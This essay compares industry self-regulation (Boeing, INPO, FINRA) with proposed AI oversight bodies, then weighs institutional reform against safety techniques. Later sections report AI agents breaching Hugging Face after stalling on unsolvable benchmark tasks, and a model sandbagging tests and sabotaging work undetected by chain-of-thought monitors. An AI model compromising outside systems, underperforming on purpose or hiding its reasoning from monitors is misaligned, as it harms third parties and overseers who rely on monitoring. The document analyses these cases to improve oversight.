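In delegated oversight, a regulator lets the regulated firm, or a private body, do part of the checking. This lets a regulator that cannot hire enough experts use the firm's engineers, who see the product every day and know it better than any official. In 2019 the acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8bn to do the certification work it had delegated.

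Delegated oversight is risky because an engineer who inspects an employer's design on the regulator's behalf still depends on that employer for pay and promotion. The regulator may also gradually lose the ability to tell whether the engineer did the job well.

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, with or without government backing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one. Older industries have tried self-regulation both with and without government backing, and the results have been very different.

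### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Until 2009 the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers to check designs on its behalf, and they reported to FAA staff. The FAA then gave Boeing a broader authorisation, which let the company choose the engineers and have them report to its own managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the inspector general of the US transport department.

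Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The company also wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if regulators required such training, so anything that made MCAS look new or important could cost it money.

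In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail about four times as far, and a single faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents describing the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not. The training staff agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because they believed it would almost never operate in normal flight.

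In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged that the outcome would have been catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The House transport committee found in its September 2020 report that four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the result and that none had reported it to the agency.

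On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

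In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who did the FAA's checking. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had a warning about its own checkers almost two years before the first MAX crash. Because the survey came before the crash, hindsight cannot explain the answers.

The House committee also found a failure besides delegation. FAA managers had overruled their own specialists, including on whether the MAX's rudder cables had enough protection, where Boeing had objected to the cost of a change. Hiring more FAA staff would not have helped if managers had kept siding with Boeing. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5bn. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the pilots, the only person prosecuted.

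Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and these employees may speak directly to FAA staff. Managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. Before the FAA delegates work on a new critical feature, it must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

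These changes rightly address how information travelled, but the employees still work for Boeing. In 2024, an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation harder but not impossible.

### The nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Its first head was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of its early staff came from the nuclear navy.

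INPO sends a team, including engineers from other operators, to each plant roughly every two years. The team watches people work for about two weeks and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO's president presented the ratings at a private annual meeting of chief executives. They all saw how every company was rated, and those with the worst plants had to face their peers. Poor ratings also raised the premiums that operators paid to the insurer they jointly owned.

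Rees explained the operators' unusual cooperation by their shared fate. After Three Mile Island they believed that the public would not distinguish between companies, and that another serious accident anywhere could close every plant. Suppose there are fifty operators, each with a 0.2% chance of a serious accident in a given year. The chance that at least one has an accident is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

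Even if an operator made its own plants perfect, this risk would fall only to about 9.3%. Almost all the danger to its business comes from other companies, so it has a strong reason to pay for inspecting them and to let them inspect it.

Peer pressure also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which, unlike INPO, could shut a plant down. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a severe letter about its managers, and the company's two top executives left.

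Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years and there was no comparable group of operators outside INPO. Both bodies also missed severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

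Critics object mainly to INPO's secrecy. It gives its evaluations to operators in confidence, and the NRC can read them but people who live near a plant cannot. A public interest group sued for some of INPO's reports and lost in 1992, when a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them. INPO argues that staff would be less frank if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is plausible, and the NRC's access limits the harm. But if the NRC became complacent too, outsiders would be unlikely to notice. The same secrecy would be much harder to defend in an AI body whose files no regulator read.

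### FINRA as a model for AI

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants AI oversight modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals, monitors the markets for manipulation and is funded by members' fees. Federal law requires almost all brokers who deal with the public to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, approves its rules and hears appeals.

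In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis called for a federally overseen body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the process was shown to work, companies would have to take part in order to sell in the United States. The body could coordinate a slowdown if the tests found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

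Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the FAA that would have the power, from its first day, to block a release. The Boeing 737 MAX shows a limit of that model, because the FAA always had the power to refuse certification, but the people deciding whether to use it lacked the facts.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes other problems that FINRA's structure leaves open for AI. Industry funding resembles the arrangement before the 2008 crash, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. FINRA addresses this by having more public governors than industry ones, but public governors can also acquire conflicts of interest. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be a more valuable target for foreign spies than brokers' records have ever been.

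Their most useful proposal is to let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but bar them from funding the people who define what "safe" means. Companies could still lobby those people, but they could not threaten to cut their funding whenever a standard became inconvenient.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Trump administration considered a plan of this kind in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with a body of their own, without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or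 early 2027. By 4 December they had not announced a launch.

According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of that report, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, partly because the federal testing centre already does some testing with limited resources.

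Candidates under discussion included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, as leader and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as scientific adviser, though the group had not yet approached all of them. Barnes would bring expertise and some independence from the companies, but an authority that accredits evaluators would need to exclude her from decisions about METR or its competitors.

The largest gap in the plan for an AI standards authority concerns the authority's enforcement powers. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the reports did not describe them. FINRA can end a broker's career because the law forbids most brokers to work outside it. By contrast, OpenAI could still train and sell models if the AI authority expelled it. Expulsion would deter companies only if customers, insurers or governments treated membership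 as necessary. A private agreement among competitors to delay their products might also break competition law, though the risk would be smaller if a public agency approved the rules.

Meta argues that no public or private body should coordinate safety standards for the industry and that each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The argument has some force, since a company could not then use a certificate to deflect blame, and a single set of tests could leave the whole industry with the same blind spot. But Meta's approach works only if companies pay for the harm they cause, and a developer that would bear only a small part of a disaster's cost will still take too much risk.

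Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, worry that they could eventually face standards written by their largest competitors. 李 reports that Meta and many of these developers would probably stay outside the first round of assessments but might come under the rules later, once their models were capable enough. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, similarly called Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026)).

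This complaint is partly justified, because fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If testing and audits cost $20m a year, they would take 0.05% of revenue at a company earning $40bn and 20% at one earning $100m. The authority could reduce the problem by scaling its fees to revenue and testing only models above a capability threshold. It should also give open developers the board seats that Hassabis proposed. But it should not exempt dangerous open models. Testing before release is more important for them because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

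### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the news about the authority, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control: monitoring its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text, which makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to Meta's position, which helps explain why Meta could sign.

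The accord describes sensible internal practice. It covers monitoring models during training as well as after release, which many laws do not, and it specifically calls for models not to hack into other systems. But it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* pointed out, and it provides no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules.

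| | FINRA | Planned AI authority | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Three founders; wider membership undecided | Six companies that chose to sign |
| Funding | Members' fees | Not announced; Hassabis expected mostly industry money | No common fund |
| Power to sanction | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out | None |
| Government backing | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None in the September plan | The president's signature, without legal force |

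After a chemical leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt a code of safety and environmental practice but at first had no outside checks or explicit penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members had improved their pollution records more slowly than other chemical companies. Companies with poor records may have joined to improve their reputations. The study measured emissions, not disasters, but it gives reason to doubt that signing the accord is strong evidence of how a company behaves.

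The accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its steps into law. A federal task force, announced on 4 October, had 120 days (until about the start of February 2027) to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In early December the accord was still voluntary, and Trump was encouraging "self-policing", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

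### Two California bills

California lawmakers have considered a middle course in which private experts check AI systems under state supervision. The spring 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Each body would submit a plan for dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The attorney general could revoke a body's designation if it became dependent on the industry or its methods became outdated.

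Certification would be voluntary, but it would give developers an advantage in court. If a certified model injured someone, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have to prove otherwise. The certificate would therefore have financial consequences, as INPO's ratings do through insurance. But while a poor INPO rating raises a nuclear operator's costs, a certificate would lower an AI developer's costs even if the certifier had been careless.

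Certification could lead companies to accept more risk. By the earlier rule of thumb, a company that stands to gain $1bn and could lose $20bn tolerates a 5% risk. If certification halves its expected liability to $10bn, it will tolerate 10%. The certifier would then have to halve the risk, by finding and fixing problems, just to offset the weaker incentive. If several certifiers competed for customers, developers could also look for the most lenient one. The bill would be safer if the presumption applied only when the developer had given the certifier every relevant test result, including unfavourable ones.

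The 2025 version of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that the bill covers, and would let people report an enrolled auditor's misconduct to the agency. A registry would not measure the quality of an audit, but it could help the agency see when several clients or employees had complained about the same firm, which no single company would learn by itself.

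The two bills would complement each other, and neither needs the consent of the largest developers. But SB 813 gives officials no way to stop an uncertified model, so a company that can afford to defend itself in court could ignore the scheme.

### Which nuclear conditions the AI industry meets

Self-regulation worked comparatively well for nuclear power because several conditions held at once.

| Condition in the nuclear case | Does the AI industry meet it? |
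|---|---|
| A limited number of firms using similar technology | Yes, at the frontier |
| One firm's accident threatens all the others | Partly |
| Firms do not compete for the same customers | No |
| Every operator belongs | No |
| Peers inspect one another and share what they learn | No |
| A poor rating costs money | No |
| A public regulator can shut an operation down | Partly, in the EU; not in general in the US |

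AI companies have begun to show signs of the shared fate that Rees described. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records, and federal officials reportedly demanded documents from both companies. A catastrophe at one developer could well lead to a ban on all of them.

AI companies are hostages of each other only for accidents severe enough to turn regulators or customers against the whole industry. After a smaller accident, a business that distrusts OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day, whereas a family that distrusted its local nuclear operator in 1985 could not buy electricity from another one. If a smaller accident at one company would cost a rival $5bn in new regulation but bring it $8bn from new customers, the rival has little reason to spend money on preventing it, and some reason to keep its best safety methods to itself.

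Inspection by competitors is also harder to arrange in AI than in nuclear power. A nuclear engineer could walk through another company's plant without learning anything that would take away its customers, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn how to build a better model. Outside evaluators avoid this problem but lack the authority of a peer who runs the same kind of system every day. The nearest equivalent to peer inspectors might be recently retired engineers from several companies, barred from returning to the industry for a year or two.

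Governments could supply some of the missing conditions without first designing a complete regulator. They could require any company above a capability threshold to join the authority, read the authority's confidential reports, and act when it reports that a member has refused to fix a serious fault. As the Boeing case showed, officials would also need their own route to the authority's inspectors. They should survey the inspectors anonymously every year about pressure from the companies, and the results should go straight to the government. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) also draws on finance to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. An authority launched on the September plan could write common tests and rules for reporting incidents, but it could not order a shutdown, as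 the NRC did at Peach Bottom after the company had ignored years of criticism.

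## Whether institutions or safety techniques do more

Boards, reviewers and regulators can stop a dangerous AI model only if someone can tell that it is dangerous. For that they depend on safety techniques, such as training methods that make a model more honest, monitoring for misconduct, and environments that a model cannot leave. Money and skilled people are limited, so companies, governments and donors have to divide both between these techniques and the organisations that use them.

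Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that people can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Both are necessary, because a shutdown mechanism gives little protection unless it works and someone is in a position to use it. The dispute is about which would benefit more from additional effort.

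### The case for institutions

A technique protects people only if every organisation that could cause the harm uses it. Suppose researchers found a way to make any advanced AI safe with 10% more effort. If five developers each had an 80% chance of making that effort, independently of the others, the chance that all five did so would be only 33%. A method that took less effort would help, but so would a law requiring all five to use the existing one.

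The Effective Institutions Project, a working group that looks for ways to improve decisions at powerful organisations, published a framework in 2021 for choosing between reforms. The group judges a decision by the process, not the result. In a good process, an institution acts on its stated goals, gives important decisions enough attention, considers enough options and predicts accurately. Reformers can improve the decision makers' skills, for example through training, or change their incentives and power. To compare reforms, they estimate how much good each would do, how long it would last, how much their own involvement adds, what it costs and whether it could backfire. A reform could backfire by making an institution more skilled at pursuing narrow aims. For example, an AI company that learned to forecast better might use the skill mainly to beat its rivals.

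The Effective Institutions Project assessed 41 institutions and placed OpenAI and DeepMind among the ten where reform looked most valuable. It put the chance of a disaster from any cause in the next century from which civilisation never recovers at about 8%. Well-funded reform of the 41 institutions might cut that risk by up to 1.2 percentage points, or 15% of the total. The group asked readers not to take such numbers literally, and the exercise took no more than about 300 hours. The group also assumed that the reforms would be well designed, so its estimate indicates where good reforms would matter most but doesn't show that anyone knows how to carry them out.

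### The case for techniques

An organisation needs ways to measure a model's risks in order to judge them well. A wiser board at Anthropic would still have faced ambiguous test results on biological weapons. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update. When it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it had alignment tests, and without them it might not have known there was a problem.

Reform may also be too slow and too vague. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has given both reasons for not focusing on improving institutions in general. Advanced AI may arrive before ideas such as prediction markets or new voting systems grow beyond small experiments and influence national decisions. It is also very hard to find a reform that improves all of an institution's decisions, because the reform's long-run effects depend on circumstances. He preferred to identify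 the measures that would reduce the largest risks, and then the institutional changes that would help people assess and adopt those measures. Some pessimists about governments go further and want researchers to solve the technical problem early, while only one company has to get it right.

These objections are much stronger against broad reforms than against specific rules. The federal whistleblower bill was still pending 18 months after its introduction, but about six weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced its rule on pausing when there is an alert. Karnofsky (2024) himself argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* for adopting risk management practices early and improving them through use, which supports reforming institutions as quickly as companies develop products.

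### A model with two factors

A simple model can help to locate the disagreement, though it is only an illustration and its numbers are invented. Let t be the chance that a technique would catch a problem, and a the chance that the organisation uses the technique and acts on the result. The chance of averting the harm is then

t × a

If t is 0.8 and a is 0.3, the organisation prevents the harm 24% of the time. Adding 0.1 to a raises this to 32%, while adding 0.1 to t raises it only to 27%.

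| t | a | Harm averted | Gain from adding 0.1 to a | Gain from adding 0.1 to t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 24% | 8 points | 3 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 14% | 2 points | 7 points |

An equal addition helps more when made to the smaller factor, so the ranking reverses once a is larger than t. A difference in cost can also reverse the ranking. In the first row, if raising a by 0.1 cost three times as much as raising t by 0.1, the money needed to raise t by 0.1 would gain 3 points if spent on t and 2.7 points if spent on a.

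Medicine has a published model of the same form. Woolf and Johnson (2005), in *The Break-Even Point*, multiplied how well a drug works by the share of eligible patients who receive it. Aspirin prevented 23% of repeat strokes among people who took it, but only 58% of eligible Americans received such treatment, so it prevented about 13% overall. Giving it to every eligible patient would have prevented 23%. To match that without reaching more patients, a new drug would have had to prevent 40% of repeat strokes, a 74% improvement on aspirin. The newer drugs that companies tested were only 10% to 12% better.

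Woolf and Johnson concede that no treatment reaches everybody. They also point out that in American medicine, drug companies pay for new drugs while hospitals and governments pay for delivery, so nobody controls both budgets. The chief executive of an AI company controls both, so the comparison is more useful for AI companies.

The two factors also affect each other. A monitor with fewer false alarms makes staff more willing to believe the next alert, which raises *a*. A company's leaders affect *t* when they decide how much computing power safety researchers get, or whether to build a model whose reasoning people can read. A technique can also lower *a* if it makes people overconfident.

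Multiplying the averages can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all problems are familiar and half are new, and monitors catch all the familiar ones and 60% of the new ones, so t averages 0.8. If staff act on 60% of alerts about familiar problems and ignore alerts about new ones, a averages 0.3. The product of the averages is 24%, but the company averts 30% of the harm. If staff have grown used to familiar problems and instead act on 60% of alerts about new ones, a still averages 0.3, but the company averts only 18%.

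### Checklists, seat belts and skidding cars

No study directly compares the effects of institutions and safety techniques for AI. Studies from other fields show that organisations can achieve a lot without new technology. In the Gujarat experiment, changing how auditors were assigned and paid cut false reports by about 80%, and random safety inspections in California reduced injuries by 9.4%. The evidence from surgery is less encouraging.

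*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Staff paused at three points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario later required hospitals to use such a checklist and publish how often they did. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant.

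The Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. One likely explanation is that some staff ticked the boxes without having the conversations the list should prompt. The eight hospitals in the first study, by contrast, had chosen to take part and had local teams to introduce the checklist. If so, Ontario's mandate got forms completed but did much less to prompt the conversations. But the first study had no comparison group, so other improvements may explain part of its large effect. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk to begin with, and the data could not rule out a moderate fall in deaths.

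Road safety shows that a mandate can work well when the technology needs little cooperation from users. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimated that it prevented about a third of single-vehicle crashes in cars and more than half of those in sport utility vehicles. Only 29% of new vehicles had it in the 2006 model year, and a 2007 rule required it on all new light vehicles by the 2012 model year. Because drivers did not have to do anything, installing the system was nearly enough to secure the benefit. The rule accounts for only part of the increase, since NHTSA expected 71% of new vehicles to have the system by 2011 even without it. The rule also depended on the engineers who had invented the system and the researchers who had measured its effect.

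Seat belts needed more cooperation. NHTSA estimates that a lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45%. In 1983, only about 14% of Americans wore one, so on the simple model belts prevented about 6% of the deaths that would have occurred without them. Even a perfect belt would have prevented only 14% at that rate of use. By 2019, after decades of state laws, police enforcement and publicity, about 90% of people wore belts, which implies that belts prevented about 41% of deaths. The real gain was probably smaller at first, because the most reckless drivers tend to be the last to buckle up. Too much pressure can also provoke a backlash. Many 1974 cars would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts, and drivers hated this so much that Congress barred regulators from requiring it.

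An AI safety case is like the surgical checklist in that it helps only if people use it to look for danger. A system that automatically ends a test when nobody answers an alert is more like a car's stability control, which works without the driver's help. A regulator with few inspectors would therefore probably get more from requiring automatic shutdown than from requiring safety cases, provided the shutdown works.

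### OpenAI's claims about the Hugging Face attack

According to OpenAI's incident report, the monitoring the company later deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This monitoring examines a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning the model writes as it works. OpenAI already had such monitoring but had used it mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff, and less on research work. It has since revised the monitors and extended them, so the claimed improvement comes partly from a better technique and partly from wider use.

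An earlier alert would have prevented the attack only if someone had acted on it, and staff had let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. The new monitoring would therefore have helped much more alongside OpenAI's later rule on pausing. OpenAI also made its claim after studying this attack in detail, and monitors usually do better on attacks their designers already know.

The other claim is that the models' tendency to compromise outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold in the settings OpenAI uses for its products, which include written instructions to stay within bounds and the software that connects the model to its tools. OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary, and it measured the effect with a test it created after the attack.

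If the result holds, OpenAI already had a powerful safeguard that was easy to apply but was not using it in its research. However, it left some protections off to measure the most that the models could do, and filters that block hacking would defeat the purpose of a hacking test. A company running such tests needs a stronger closed environment, and building one is partly a technical problem.

A simpler remedy may have been for OpenAI to set aside the 198 of the test's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. The test's creators had suggested that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents kept trying, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way out. Setting the unsolved tasks aside would have required no new science, but someone needed the time and a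 reason to check them.

The attack therefore suggests that a was the weaker factor at OpenAI in mid-2026. But an investigation like this is likely to find organisational failures, because people mainly learn about incidents that left evidence someone could have acted on. If a model causes harm without leaving traces, t is close to zero, and there are no missed warnings for an investigation to report.

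### Faster research and less readable reasoning

AI may soon make safety techniques much easier to develop. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them and tried again. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the model's abilities. The methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

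Twenty-eight experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and their methods did less well than the AI agents'. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the humans 20%, according to Anthropic. The agents had an advantage because they could learn from repeated tests, while the humans had to propose a method in one attempt. Still, giving the agents the humans' ideas as a starting point did not improve their results, so their success did not depend on expert guidance. If such work becomes routine, safety techniques could improve much faster than any board or regulator can change.

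The study's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, which are those researchers already have a good test for. It provides little evidence about dangers that nobody has learned to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* describes another risk, which can arise even if no AI sabotages the research. Much alignment research involves judgements that have no clear right answer and are hard for people to check. Human and AI reviewers could therefore miss the same systematic errors and become confident in an unsafe model. A company in that position would need reviewers who look for a different kind of evidence, and it would have to be willing to delay a model despite an apparently excellent result.

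Progress in safety techniques is also uneven. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. But Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without the monitors catching it.

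OpenAI stresses that these failures came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide. It regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. But a company relies partly on monitoring to find out whether a model is aligned. Fewer flags could mean that the model misbehaves less, that its misbehaviour is harder to see, or some of both, and the company needs other evidence to tell which. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

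Companies' design choices affect how readable that reasoning is. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which repeat some of the model's internal calculations and so could let it do more of its thinking without writing anything down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because rivals might take the design further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Such a standard would be an institutional reform that mainly protects a safety technique.

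### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks over the following five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Catastrophes included events causing more than a million deaths or more than $100bn in losses.

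The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. With "pragmatic mitigations", only five remained above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. AI with dangerous capabilities and competition between developers tied for the highest expected severity. The chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5% before mitigation and stayed above 10% afterwards, while the chance from competition fell from 16.6% to 10% or less.

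This is only weak evidence that experts think institutions can reduce competitive pressure more easily than anyone can make dangerous capabilities safe, because it relies on a cut-off that Saeri and colleagues chose only for convenience. The experts also rated the mitigations as a single package, so their answers do not show how much of the effect they expected from better techniques and how much from better institutions. They held developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks, but a developer can meet that responsibility through either techniques or institutions. They answered before the attack on Hugging Face and the study of automated researchers, either of which could have changed their minds.

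Drills with planted misconduct could provide more direct evidence by letting a company measure t and a separately. The share of planted cases that monitors flagged would estimate t, and the share of those alerts that led staff to pause would estimate a. If monitors flagged 24 of 30 cases and staff paused after 8 of the alerts, the estimates would be 0.8 for t and about 0.33 for a, and the company should work first on how staff respond. If monitors flagged only 6 cases and staff paused after 5 of the alerts, it should work first on the monitors. Staff who suspected a drill might pause more readily than usual, so the estimate of a would probably be too high.
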